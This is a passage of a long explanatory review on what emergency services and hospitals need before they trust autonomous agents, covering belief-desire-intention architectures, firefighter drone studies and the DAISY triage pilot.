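# Trustworthy autonomous agents in disaster response and medical care: what adoption requires and how belief-desire-intention agents are argued to meet it

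## Autonomous agents, trust and assurance: the basic ideas

An autonomous agent is a software system, with or without a robot body, that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Emergency services and hospitals are testing such agents in work where a wrong decision can kill someone, and they and their regulators want good reasons to rely on an agent before they let it act. One fairly old proposal for providing those reasons is to build the agent from explicit beliefs, goals and plans that people can read. Such an agent is called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

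Suppose a drone is searching a flooded district for survivors. Its battery is down to a third when its heat camera picks up a faint warm patch on a roof four streets away. It can go and look or fly home. If it flies home and the patch is a child, the child may die before the next flight. If it goes to look and comes down in the water, the rescue teams lose their only view of the streets they have not reached.

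Now suppose an agent controls a patient's insulin pump on a hospital ward at night, and the glucose sensor shows a steep fall. The agent can cut the insulin, or it can keep delivering it and call a nurse who is busy with someone else. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma and death, but too little for long enough can also kill a patient whose body makes none. The sensor may also be wrong, because a sleeping patient who rolls onto it can make it read low.

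### Advising, acting and relying

De Silva and Mycroft (2022), in *Toward trustworthy programming for autonomous concurrent systems*, describe autonomous systems as able to "independently make decisions and act on them with limited human intervention". Their ability to act separates them from decision support. In decision support, the ward software only displays a suggested dose and the nurse sets the pump, so the nurse can check every decision. If the software sets the pump itself, it has to be checked beforehand or monitored as it runs. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a nurse who gets forty suggestions a night and accepts all of them provides little check on the software.

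Both the drone and the pump are safety-critical, meaning their failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Singh, Rao and Georgeff's textbook chapter *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence) already described agents in production environments where misbehaviour could easily cause loss of life or property. Whether a program is safety-critical depends on its use as well as on the program itself. For example, the same route-planning code is safety-critical in an ambulance but harmless in a video game.

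Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other. A fire crew may refuse to use a drone that would have helped them, and a tired doctor may approve everything a dosing agent does without checking because it has been right all week.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) is a roadmap that grew out of a workshop of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. It counts a system as trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. But a buyer has no outcomes to look at yet and must rely on properties that someone can examine in advance. The roadmap names many such properties, including explainability, robustness in uncertain surroundings, security, governance, and assurance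 through verification and validation. It also says that people will trust a system to act safely only if they can see it doing so, which means that a safe system can still fail to win trust.

### Meeting the specification and failing the users

Verification means checking that a system satisfies its written specification. Validation means checking that the system and its specification are what the users need.

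Suppose the drone's specification contains two requirements: photograph every square of the search grid, and never fly within ten metres of a building. The engineers verify both. During a search, the drone meets both requirements and reports full coverage and nobody found. But several people are at upstairs windows, under the eaves, where a camera ten metres away and above the roofline can't see them. The incident commander marks those streets as clear and sends the boats elsewhere. The software worked as specified, but the specification left out what a commander takes "searched" to mean. Only someone who knows how commanders use a coverage map would have noticed the omission.

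Real medical software has had a similar problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite work on systems for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs that reached high accuracy by exploiting irrelevant variables in the images rather than identifying the disease. Such a system would meet a specification that requires a certain accuracy on a certain set of test images, but it may do badly at another hospital where those variables are different.

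According to the roadmap, testing, formal proof and monitoring during operation all need a specification. If the specification is wrong or missing, more testing, proof or monitoring won't help much. How hard the specification is to write therefore matters a great deal, and this depends on the setting.

### What is hard to specify in a hospital and in a disaster

The roadmap sorts autonomous systems into four categories, based on whether there is one agent or several and whether people interact with the agents as part of the system or its environment.

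| Category | Domains discussed | What is hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Automated driving, drones | Acceptable driving, in a form machines can read; the actions of other road users; what a drone should do beyond the limits of its training |
| Several agents | Robot swarms | Group behaviour that emerges when many robots interact |
| One agent assisting a person | AI in healthcare, human–robot interaction | "Black box" models; faithful explanations; a person's state of mind |
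| Several agents working with people | Emergencies and disaster relief | Collaboration with different kinds of people; security of data that many agencies share |

Medical care roughly fits the third row and disaster relief the fourth, but the rows describe deployments rather than whole sectors. A single drone over an evacuated district belongs in the first row, whatever the emergency. A hospital where a dozen delivery robots share corridors with nurses and patients is closer to the fourth row than the third.

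Clinicians have not historically written down their expertise explicitly, so it is hard to list what a good diagnostic system should do. Some requirements are clear, such as giving the same answer regardless of the make of scanner or the person operating it, and covering the full range of conditions and severities. But the biological features that decide a difficult case are ambiguous, and experts disagree about them. Deep learning adds a further problem, because the developer must specify the behaviour of a model whose inner workings nobody can read directly. For robots that assist patients, people vary greatly, and the robot has to infer what a person wants or intends, often from sparse sensor data.

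For example, the insulin pump's rule "Reduce the insulin when glucose is falling fast" fits on one line, but it is much harder to write down when to believe a reading, which patients the rule is wrong for, and what an experienced nurse would notice before overriding it.

Disasters differ in type, scale, additional hazards, and the number and location of the injured. They leave little time to act, and several organisations respond at once. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore want emergency agents to have both functional requirements and social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. Whether a search drone may film through bedroom windows is a SLEEC question, and the answer may be different during a flood than on an ordinary day. Emergencies involve many such exceptions, and someone has to specify which rules can be overridden, when, and on whose authority. The designers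 must also specify how the people involved will behave, which the roadmap lists among the main difficulties. Agencies and individuals also share data during a response. Encryption and firewalls protect this data only if the agencies also trust each other enough to use the shared system, so the specification has to cover the technical and social sides together.

All this is the considered opinion of one national research community. The roadmap identifies problems but does not measure how often they cause a project to fail. It also deliberately leaves for later how to formalise such requirements.

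### Written rules and learned behaviour

Symbolic decision-making uses explicit statements and rules, such as "if the battery is below a third and there is no confirmed survivor, return to base." A fire officer can read this rule, object to it, and ask for the threshold to be lowered to a quarter. In learned decision-making, a training procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, often a neural network with millions of parameters or more, until its outputs score well on examples or in simulation. A drone trained this way might behave exactly as the rule describes, but it may contain no explicit rule about batteries that the officer could read or ask to change.

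Learning does much better on tasks for which nobody can write workable if-then rules, such as telling a person from a warm chimney in a thermal image. A sensible design may well use both learning and written rules.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose an architecture in which software that may include neural networks processes the raw sensor data. A BDI agent interprets the result as logical statements, such as "there is an obstacle between waypoint A and waypoint B". It then uses these statements to choose a plan and sends instructions to the motors. This design confines machine learning to narrower functions such as classifying images. Their worked example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings, but this is a vision paper and they leave implementation to future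 work.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

A BDI agent has beliefs (stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be false), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). A plan is a written rule with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a sequence of actions or subgoals. The agent works through its plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention is a commitment, not just a strong desire. People fit their other plans around an intention and typically reconsider it only when something significant changes. This appealed to engineers because a robot with limited time can't rethink everything at every moment either. In the 1980s, researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, built the Procedural Reasoning System on this model.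 *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a test of the system on a mobile robot called Flakey, in a space-station scenario with navigation and emergency tasks. The system represented beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. The robot could start acting on a partly elaborated plan, where most earlier planners worked everything out first, and it could change its goals as the situation changed.

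Another early application was fault detection in the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring thrusters. The mission controllers themselves wrote the plans for dealing with the thrusters, which is a small piece of evidence that people who know the job can work in this format. A little later, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intentions a formal meaning, with equal standing to belief and desire, in a logic where time branches into possible futures. Nobody could prove anything about what an agent believes or intends without a formal meaning for those terms. Rao and Georgeff (1995) then connected the theory to a practical interpreter, the program that runs such an agent, and described OASIS, an air-traffic management system then under test at Sydney airport.

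### The argument for adoption

The argument that emergency services and hospitals should prefer belief-desire-intention agents rests on several claims. People write the plans before the agent goes into service, and the agent chooses among them, so its behaviour is predictable. The plans consist of goals, conditions and actions in terms that users already know, so users can read and check them. The agent acts on stated beliefs, so it can explain its actions afterwards. The plans and the cycle that runs them have a precise meaning, so engineers can prove properties of the agent's decisions. The last claim is that learned decision-making is much weaker in all these respects, and that this will hold back its adoption in settings where mistakes can kill people.

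Each "so" in that chain needs testing. For predictability, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* puts the weight on commitment.

 

According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an agent is easier to anticipate if it keeps to its intentions while conditions hold instead of re-planning at every disturbance. Someone must still decide how often the agent reconsiders, which trades stability against responsiveness. For example, a drone committed to flying home is predictable, but it may pass a survivor without stopping. Having many possible plans also makes an agent harder to anticipate. An agent with ten subgoals in a row and three usable plans for each has 3^10 = 59,049 ways through the job, even before any plan fails, which is too many for anyone at an incident to keep in mind.

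Readability depends on the reader. The Shuttle's mission controllers had technical training and time to learn a notation, but a ward sister or a watch commander may have neither. The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who receives it. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that logical reasoning over explicit beliefs makes explanations easier to build, but they note that some existing methods rely on debugging features, and that the explanations these produce may suit software developers better than anyone else.

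Techniques such as model checking, which automatically explores every state a program can reach, can prove that an agent always decides correctly given what it believes, but not that its beliefs are true. If the image classifier labels the child on the roof as a chimney, the drone will turn for home, because that is the correct decision given its false belief.

The contrast with learned agents has also shifted, because many newer agents run on large language models. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) applies the old argument to these agents, saying that the BDI model represents beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and current "agentic AI" does not. This comparison is conceptual and not based on an experiment. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* suggests that developers can impose something like commitment on a generative model by making it proceed through validated steps unless new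 evidence or a failed condition requires it to replan. If that works well, some of the benefit of BDI agents comes from this discipline, and developers could get it without a BDI language.

Unlike the others, the last claim in the chain, about what will hold back adoption, is a prediction about firefighters, emergency managers, clinicians and patients. No analysis of the software can confirm it, so someone has to ask them.

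## What firefighters and emergency managers ask of autonomous agents

Researchers have asked responders in several countries what they want from autonomous agents, mostly through questionnaires and interviews about machines the responders had never worked with. For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, however, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) flew drones in two fire-service exercises before asking for opinions.

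### The Swiss drone exercises

Both exercises took place in autumn 2022, as part of the normal training of volunteer fire departments in two Swiss towns. One was a building fire simulated with a smoke machine, and the other was a forest fire that the exercise commander lit. The 95 participants included 67 people from the fire service, 22 paid bystanders and 6 people playing victims. The researchers gave the bystanders other activities, such as volleyball behind the building, so that they would be about as distracted as people near a real emergency.

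The drones worked as a pair. The larger one flew in from a base about 1,500 metres away, filmed the site from above and used a loudspeaker and a spotlight to communicate with people. The smaller one searched the building or the forest for victims. A "drone officer" stood beside the commander with a tablet, watched the video and passed on what seemed important. The drones were in the air one minute after the alarm, but the volunteers took another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive, so at first a drone was often the only part of the fire service on the scene and had to tell bystanders to clear the access roads.

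A hidden person controlled the drones, though the participants thought the drones were acting on their own. This method, called the Wizard of Oz technique, kept people safe and let firefighters react to an autonomous drone without anyone having to build one first. However, the exercises provide no evidence about how well an autonomous drone decides, or about what a crew does when one decides badly.

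Afterwards the researchers held 50 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but lets people depart from it, with 25 members of the fire service, all 22 bystanders and 3 of the mock victims. Interviews averaged between 13 and 19 minutes, depending on the group and the exercise. The topics were overall impressions, the drones' performance, interaction with them, their autonomy, and accountability for their actions. Li and colleagues published results mainly on the first four topics and little on accountability.

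### What people saw and what they imagined

Some of the answers describe things the speakers saw themselves, most clearly the answers about the lights. Nobody objected to the lights, which rescue crews used to find victims in the dark. One bystander found a beam pointing at the right trees easier to follow than a position on a map.

Opinions of the drone's loudspeaker were mixed. Firefighters evacuating people thought the announcements got people moving. But at one point two groups of bystanders were standing close together, and neither knew which group the drone was addressing. One bystander pointed out that if both groups obeyed an order to walk along the fence, they could meet in the middle.

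Information overload was also a problem during the exercises. The drone officer at the building fire had trouble spotting the crucial messages under pressure, so the researchers added a priority list for the forest fire exercise. The users there liked the message that popped up when the drone found a victim, but only two people gave feedback on this screen, one in each exercise.

Li and colleagues put the drones' head start at 5 to 10 minutes, and several firefighters said they had reached victims sooner because of it. But the researchers describe no comparable exercise without drones, so the claim that the drones sped up the rescue rests on the firefighters' own estimates.

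Other answers, including most of those about autonomy, were about things nobody had seen. Many participants wanted a semi-autonomous drone that proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. Some firefighters did not want a machine making moral choices during a rescue, because it lacks empathy. Higher-ranking officers tended to be more interested, since a machine can weigh many factors quickly and might make fewer errors. Participants also worried about relying too much on the drone. One firefighter imagined colleagues saying that the drone had found nothing, and then not looking for themselves. This is plausible, but the exercises didn't test it.

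A commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission unless he had practised with it ten times, because otherwise he wouldn't know how to work with it. He expected predictability to come from practice, whereas the argument for BDI agents mostly assumes that it can come from reading an agent's human-written plans beforehand.

The other remark came from an exercise commander, who already had a folder labelled "forest fire" with water points and other positions marked in advance. He wanted the drone to have the same information so that it could suggest a location for him to approve. The folder is similar to a set of plans in the BDI sense, which suggests that fire departments already write down some of what such an agent would need. But nobody in the exercises saw or tried to read an agent's plans, so it is still unclear whether firefighters could check them.

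### How reliable is reliable enough?

In *Taking a leap of faith* (2025), Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu surveyed 26 British emergency professionals between February and August 2023. Seventeen worked in fire and rescue, and the rest included four medical professionals and a cave rescuer. The survey covered machines that instruct the public, such as a drone telling an injured hiker how to keep warm. Nineteen respondents supported this use, six were neutral and one disagreed. Supporters mostly had in mind using the machines to reach difficult places, pass on information, or avoid putting their own crews in danger.

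When respondents described the risks, they mentioned reliability most often (eight times). Adaptability and unplanned human intervention came up four times each, and accountability three times. The worry about intervention is that a machine will fail at a critical moment and someone will have to go into the danger area to deal with it, which the machine was supposed to prevent. The question was open-ended, so respondents who didn't mention accountability may still have cared about it. Respondents also understood "autonomous system" broadly, counting messaging systems and a defibrillator among those they already used.

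Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about "semantic information", meaning labels that software attaches to what a robot senses, such as "victim", "gas tank, 12 metres" or "high risk". On average, respondents wanted 74.6% accuracy before they would trust such labels and 67.8% before they would find them useful. This suggests that people may be willing to use information they don't fully trust, although some respondents thought the two thresholds were the same thing.

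A fire service needs to set separate limits for missed people and false alarms, but the questionnaire did not ask for these separately, so these percentages can't serve as a requirement on their own. Suppose a drone checks 400 roofs after a flood and there are people on 4 of them. If it is right about three-quarters of the occupied roofs and three-quarters of the empty ones, it finds 3 of the 4 groups and also reports people on 99 of the 396 empty roofs. The boats then have to visit 102 roofs instead of 400, which may still be useful, but the drone has missed one group. A drone that reports "nobody" every time would be 99% accurate and find none of them.

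Two respondents declined to give a number, and their answers are arguably more helpful than the averages. One said any accuracy would do as long as responders knew how reliable the information was, and the other said the accuracy needed depends on the task.

Responders in the same survey said that slow and unstable connections to sensors, faulty devices and false information make it hard to know what is going on at a scene. The causes of mental overload in the survey included losing control of the robot. These problems concern the equipment and the radio link as much as the agent's decisions, and a better decision-making program wouldn't fix them.

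### Command posts and swarms

The fire service in Rotterdam is developing a decision aid called AIDA for its dispatchers and incident commanders. One part will find people in drone and body-camera video and tell firefighters, ambulance staff and civilians apart. Another will use past incidents to predict which vehicles to send. For *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx (2024) discussed these plans with 40 fire-service staff in 10 focus groups. Nineteen were dispatchers and 17 were incident commanders of some kind, so this study covers the command post much better than the Swiss one.

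The researchers used scenarios written to bring out conflicts. In one, a building in the centre of Rotterdam is on fire and the procedure is to send two vehicles. AIDA predicts that one will be enough. A new kind of officer, who manages all the incoming data, agrees and passes the prediction on to the dispatcher.

In the preliminary results, participants wanted this officer to know the dispatcher's and the commander's jobs well enough to tell when not to interrupt them. They also wanted the officer to support decisions rather than make them. Some expected to lose decision-making power because they would no longer understand the system's analysis. One said the system "might be better than we are, and that we cannot understand it".

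AIDA is a decision-support tool, not an autonomous agent, but people still worried about losing control of the decision. Explanations might help, but only if a dispatcher can understand them during an emergency call.

In *Use Case Design for Swarms of Firefighting UAVs via Mutual Shaping*, Tzoumas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) analysed 18.5 hours of interviews with 15 firefighters from around the world. The firefighters saw uses for drone swarms before, during and after a fire, most prominently patrolling high-risk areas for wildfires over long periods. Patrolling is a fairly cautious place to start because it is tedious work that involves no crowds to direct or victims waiting for help. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on swarm interfaces in which firefighters wanted to control how much autonomy the drones had.

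### Fairness between victims and effects on responders

When an agent decides where to search first, it also decides which people must wait for help. In *Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm*, Duca, Russo and Sangermano (2024) review the ethical questions and give the example of irregular migrants who don't appear in official databases. An agent that uses those databases to estimate how many people are in a building may overlook them.

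Readable plans make it possible to object to a plan's assumptions, but someone with the relevant local knowledge still has to raise the objection. For example, a plan might send drones first to the buildings with the most registered residents. A fire officer could find this sensible unless they knew that the house at the end of the road has three registered residents but about twenty people living there.

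Duca and colleagues also argue the opposite, that people at the scene have prejudices too, and that an agent could allocate help according to a public policy instead of one person's judgement. Both arguments seem right to me in principle, but neither comes with data on which victims an agent reached first.

Automation can also harm responders. *Values for Responsible AI Based Decision Aid for Fire Services* (Mioch, 2024) lists effects that AIDA's video analysis might have on staff. Commanders may know more about the scene, but cases of post-traumatic stress may increase because video of incidents is available. Dispatchers' role may matter less. Staff may also face consequences for not acting on information from the AI. This could undermine human control, because a commander would be easier to blame for wrongly overruling the system, which is on record, than for following its bad advice.

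Duca and colleagues separate responsibility (a duty to act properly), accountability (having to answer for the result) and legal liability (having to pay for the damage). When an agent sends a crew to the wrong building, the developer, the commander and the fire service may each bear a different one. The review also mentions that a machine can't comfort victims as a human rescuer can, although it may reach a trapped person long before any human.

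Autonomous systems that are not part of an emergency response can still obstruct it. Unlike most of the concerns above, this one comes from real incidents. Duca and colleagues cite reports from San Francisco of driverless vehicles blocking emergency zones, interfering with fire equipment and delaying crews.

### The needs and how to test them

The table restates these findings as needs that a fire service could check in an exercise. The tests are suggestions, and each service would have to set its own time limits and acceptable error rates.

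| Need | Observable test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The drone does not overload the commander | Run the same exercise with and without the drone; mix urgent messages into routine traffic and count how many the commander acts on in time | Strongest: Li and colleagues, Mioch and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues, with three different methods |
| A person can refuse a proposal or take over | Order the drone to stop at an unexpected moment and time its response; check that it never carries out a proposal that needed approval and did not get it | Good for human decisions: Li and colleagues, Mioch and colleagues; nobody tested a takeover |
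| Crews know how reliable its reports are | Hide dummies in smoke and darkness; count missed dummies and false alarms separately, and compare them with the stated error rates | Good: Nichele and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues |
| Someone can answer for each decision | Pick a decision afterwards; an outsider must be able to find out from the records who approved it and what they knew | Moderate: a few mentions in Nichele and colleagues, and one effect listed by Mioch |
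| Crews still check for themselves | Have the drone report an occupied room as empty and see whether anyone looks | Moderate: Li and colleagues and Mioch, both about expected effects |
| Instructions reach the right people | Put two groups close together, address one and count who moves | One study saw the problem: Li and colleagues |
| Crews know what the drone will do if the link fails | Have the crew write down what they expect, cut the link without warning and compare | Indirect: Ruan and colleagues report bad connections, but did not ask about this behaviour |
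| The search does not neglect unregistered people | Leave some mock victims off the residents' list and compare how long the search takes to reach each group | Argument only: Duca and colleagues |

A learned system that passed every test would meet these needs just as well as a BDI agent. The BDI agent's possible advantage is that a crew could read some of its planned responses before the test. For example, a plan might tell the drone to climb to 60 metres and fly home if it loses contact for thirty seconds. The crew would still need to test the drone, because the plan doesn't show whether the drone can detect that it has lost contact.

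### What exercises and interviews cannot show

The Swiss participants knew they were in an exercise and nobody would die. Ruan and colleagues' respondents blamed their overload partly on 24-hour shifts, heat inside protective suits and the sight of injured people. A single evening exercise involves little of this, so a screen that seems manageable there may overload responders on the second night of a flood.

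Stress may also change whether people follow instructions. Li and colleagues discuss the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters, and a well-known analysis that attributed the deaths partly to poor communication and distrust of the commander's decisions. Interviews cannot establish whether a crew would follow an unexpected instruction from a drone when a fire is very close.

Almost none of the evidence comes from victims. The six mock victims in Switzerland came from the fire departments, and the researchers interviewed only three of them. These people knew what a rescue looks like and were not hurt. The British responders said that panic, confusion, intoxication and language barriers can keep people from following a human rescuer's instructions, and a drone giving instructions through a loudspeaker will face the same problems.

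It is also unclear whether stated needs predict adoption. Ruan and colleagues found their respondents through professional contacts, and most already liked robots. Nichele and colleagues recruited partly through their project's industry partners. Responders in the British survey expected the public to resist instructions from a machine, but in earlier simulated emergencies that Nichele and colleagues describe, most participants did what the robot told them. Simulations have their own problems, but these results are a reason not to treat the responders' forecast as a finding about the public.

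Practical obstacles may matter more than any of the needs in the table. The British responders worried about the cost of replacing a lost machine and the time it takes to set one up. According to *Conceptual design of a wildfire emergency response system*, drone use in wildfire response remains ad hoc, and flight rules still restrict autonomy and flying beyond the operator's sight. A fire service could therefore get a drone that meets all its stated needs and still not use it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow several services for a year or two after they receive a drone that passes the tests, and count how often they use it.

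## What clinicians and patients ask of autonomous agents

The firefighters and emergency managers gave their views on machines whose rules they had never read. In emergency medicine, a British project has tried DAISY, a system built from readable rules, on real patients. The name is short for Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted Triage, and triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care.

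### From a patient's answers to a clinician's decision

*Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System* (Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes DAISY. A patient who agrees to use it goes to a bay with a humanoid robot, a touchscreen and medical devices. The patient enters their age, sex, symptoms and the affected part of the body, then uses the devices to measure their own temperature, blood pressure, pulse and other vital signs.

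A rule-based algorithm called dAvInci, which an emergency medicine expert designed, compares this information with a rule for each possible illness. Each rule has four conditions, and an illness goes into the report only if the patient meets all four. The rule for possible meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, is:

- Demographic: any patient.
- Anatomical: the problem is in the head or neck.
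- Subjective: a rash, or sensitivity to light, or headache together with vomiting.
- Objective: at least two of an abnormal temperature (below 36 °C or above 37.9 °C), a pulse above 90 beats a minute, and more than 20 breaths a minute.

Suppose a patient has a headache, vomiting, a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 104. They meet all four of the rule's conditions, so DAISY's report lists meningitis. A second patient has the same symptoms and temperature but takes beta blockers, which slow the heart, and has a pulse of 82 and a normal breathing rate. Only the temperature counts as an objective sign, so the report leaves out meningitis. A doctor who read the rule could notice this gap and use DAISY's interface to change the rule or add another.

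DAISY's printed report lists the symptoms, vital signs and possible illnesses, along with suggested tests, referrals and simple treatments such as painkillers and antibiotics. DAISY collects information without a clinician present, but a clinician then confirms, removes or adds to the suggestions and decides what to do.

The University of York's project page, *DAISY*, describes the system as a proof of concept for decision support. The team chose rules so that people could see how DAISY reached its suggestions and check them against a clinician's reasoning. People give much the same reason for using BDI agents, but the team does not present DAISY as one. Its algorithm applies rules to one set of answers and measurements, and has no goals or intentions to keep or drop as a patient gets worse. Evidence about DAISY can therefore support the claim that readable rules help in a hospital, but not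 the claims about commitment and changing plans.

Before any patient used DAISY, a clinician on the team invented 6,237 patients and the team's medical expert checked the output. About 82% of it was correct. Ashaolu and colleagues describe this as a share of the reports, but it is calculated from 16,995 out of 20,790, so it presumably refers to individual suggestions, of which a report can contain several. They attribute the errors to missing rules and to illnesses with more than one name. The percentage does not distinguish between these errors, although a missing rule for a serious illness could kill someone and listing an illness under its other name does little harm.

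### Nine practitioners on a system they had to imagine

For *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (2023), Townsend, Plant and colleagues interviewed nine National Health Service (NHS) practitioners who had between one month and 22 years of experience in emergency medicine. The interviews took place by video in July and August 2022 and lasted 45 minutes to an hour. The practitioners first described how triage works now. The interviewers then explained DAISY, which was still in development, and asked about it. All five researchers also worked on DAISY. Two of them independently coded the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the coded passages into themes.

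Most of the practitioners liked the idea. They hoped DAISY would take a basic history and get tests ordered earlier, and one thought it might halve the triage nurse's workload even if it could only deal with average patients. One person rejected it outright, calling it unworkable. The researchers used a language model to score the emotional tone of the transcripts from −1 to +1. Passages about DAISY averaged 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the interviews as a whole. This is weak evidence of support, since much of the rest of the interviews was about current emergency care, and people can easily sound more cheerful about a proposed improvement.

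All nine were reluctant to use DAISY until they were satisfied that it was safe and accurate. They wanted trial data, regulatory approval and a percentage showing how often its diagnoses matched those of practitioners, though they did not settle on how high that percentage should be. Some also wanted to know why DAISY had suggested a diagnosis, so they could decide which further tests to do.

One practitioner wanted proof that DAISY "does not miss anything". No triage system can meet this standard unless it marks every patient as urgent, which would defeat the purpose of triage. Like a fire service using a search drone, a hospital would need separate limits on misses and false alarms, set for each serious illness.

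The same practitioner would at first double-check everything DAISY did. That is sensible, but repeating a history the patient has already typed in uses up the time DAISY is supposed to save. DAISY saves time only once clinicians check less, and they may then miss its mistakes. Townsend and colleagues report a related worry that a clinician who has read a suggested diagnosis will look only for signs that fit it.

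Practitioners repeatedly brought up intuition, whatever their job. They described patients whose readings were normal but who looked grey or were unusually quiet. One said, "I just do not like the look of that patient." Another pointed out that doctors also use touch and smell. DAISY has only the patient's answers and measurements, so it can't detect a problem when both are normal. A developer could add a button for staff to record that a patient looks ill, and the rules could treat this as another sign. But then somebody would have to look at the patient, which is part of the job DAISY was meant to take over. The interviews can't establish how often these intuitions are right, because people tend to remember the times they were right.

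Practitioners thought DAISY might overlook body language and hesitations that suggest abuse or addiction. But some patients might find it easier to tell a machine about domestic violence or an embarrassing injury, because it wouldn't judge them.

Practitioners said that patients want to feel listened to, and one described reassurance as the biggest intervention they offer. DAISY removes some human contact at triage but could give clinicians more time with each patient later, though hospitals may use that time to see more people instead.

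### The feasibility study at Scarborough Hospital

Patients at Scarborough Hospital began using DAISY in March 2025. The hospital trust's announcement, *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals, 2025), described a six-month pilot with volunteers. Clinicians would rely only on their own diagnoses when treating these patients, so a mistake by DAISY would not affect anyone's care.

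ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, lists the design under *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024). Adults could take part if they could consent and use the system, alone or with a carer's help. The researchers excluded people with reduced consciousness, people who needed resuscitation and anyone the recruiter thought too unwell. Each patient spent up to half an hour with DAISY in a private cubicle, answered five satisfaction questions and returned to their place in the queue. The touchscreen worked only in English, although a few of the practitioners had hoped DAISY could help patients who speak other languages.

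A member of the research team stayed in the cubicle. According to the staff instructions, *Feasibility study to demonstrate patient acceptability and system performance of DAISY* (Waine, 2025), this observer used a laptop to make the robot greet the patient and thank them at the end, and clicked a "Help" command if the patient seemed to be struggling. The questions and rules ran without the observer, but the observer timed the robot's social behaviour, a little like the hidden operators in the Swiss drone exercises. Patients who found the robot attentive were therefore partly rating the observer. Staff also had to record any help they gave and any reasons people gave for declining. Those records may be more useful than the satisfaction scores because they include people who could not or would not use DAISY.

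The study appears in two registries with different details, and Health Research Authority's *DAISY* links both records to the same project. Planned enrolment is 100 in ISRCTN and 150 in Clinical Trials Finder's *DAISY*, a copy of the record from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Final enrolment was 156, and recruitment ended on 31 March 2026, after about a year instead of six months.

The registries also list different primary outcomes. ISRCTN lists whether DAISY generates a report, while a later copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov record, on Syfrah (2024), lists acceptability, based on patients' feedback scores. The two measures can give different results, because a patient can complete the process and still dislike it. The secondary outcomes include how long the process takes, how engaged patients are, and how closely DAISY's report agrees with the clinician's documented opinion.

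A study of this size can test acceptability but can do little to answer the practitioners' question about missed diagnoses. Suppose 10 of the 156 patients had an illness that triage must not miss, and DAISY flagged all 10. A system that misses a quarter of such patients would still flag all 10 about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). The most obviously ill patients were not in the study. The clinician's opinion can also be wrong, so agreement with it is not the same as accuracy.

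An earlier version of the ISRCTN record gave 30 June 2026 as the intended publication date. The April 2026 version has no results, and none seem to have been published by early October 2026. The team does not expect to share individual patient data, citing intellectual property, so outsiders will have to rely on whatever summary it publishes.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, write that DAISY "has not yet been evaluated with real patients". Their report is dated 25 June 2026 but reflects discussions at a workshop in June 2024, before the study began. The statement was correct then but is now out of date. However, there is still no published evidence on how well DAISY assesses real patients.

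### Agents that hold a conversation

Unlike DAISY, which asks patients questions that clinicians wrote, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language-model agent from Google, chooses its own questions based on what information is still missing. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on AMIE's use with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

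A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if a patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed by the conversation or asked to end it. Nobody had to stop a chat. Patients were highly satisfied and their attitudes to AI improved, while clinicians found the output useful for preparing. But patients filled in the attitude survey only after the physician had talked to each of them after the chat, corrected any errors and answered questions, so some of the improvement may be due to the physician.

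The supervision was labor-intensive, since one doctor had to watch the agent so that another could prepare for the appointment. The study doesn't show how patients or clinicians would feel about the agent without supervision. It also excluded people whose main language wasn't English, people who had only a phone to chat on, and anyone with a mental health complaint.

A smaller trial in the Netherlands tested Furhat, a robot head with a projected, moving face and a language model that drew on websites clinicians had checked. According to IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026), 21 patients with osteoarthritis and seven healthcare professionals talked to it. The patients found it pleasant and trusted its information, but not more than they trusted a clinician. The professionals accepted it as a source of information but wanted people to make moral decisions.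 They also complained that it packed too much advice into one sentence.

### What people do when they have the choice, and when they don't

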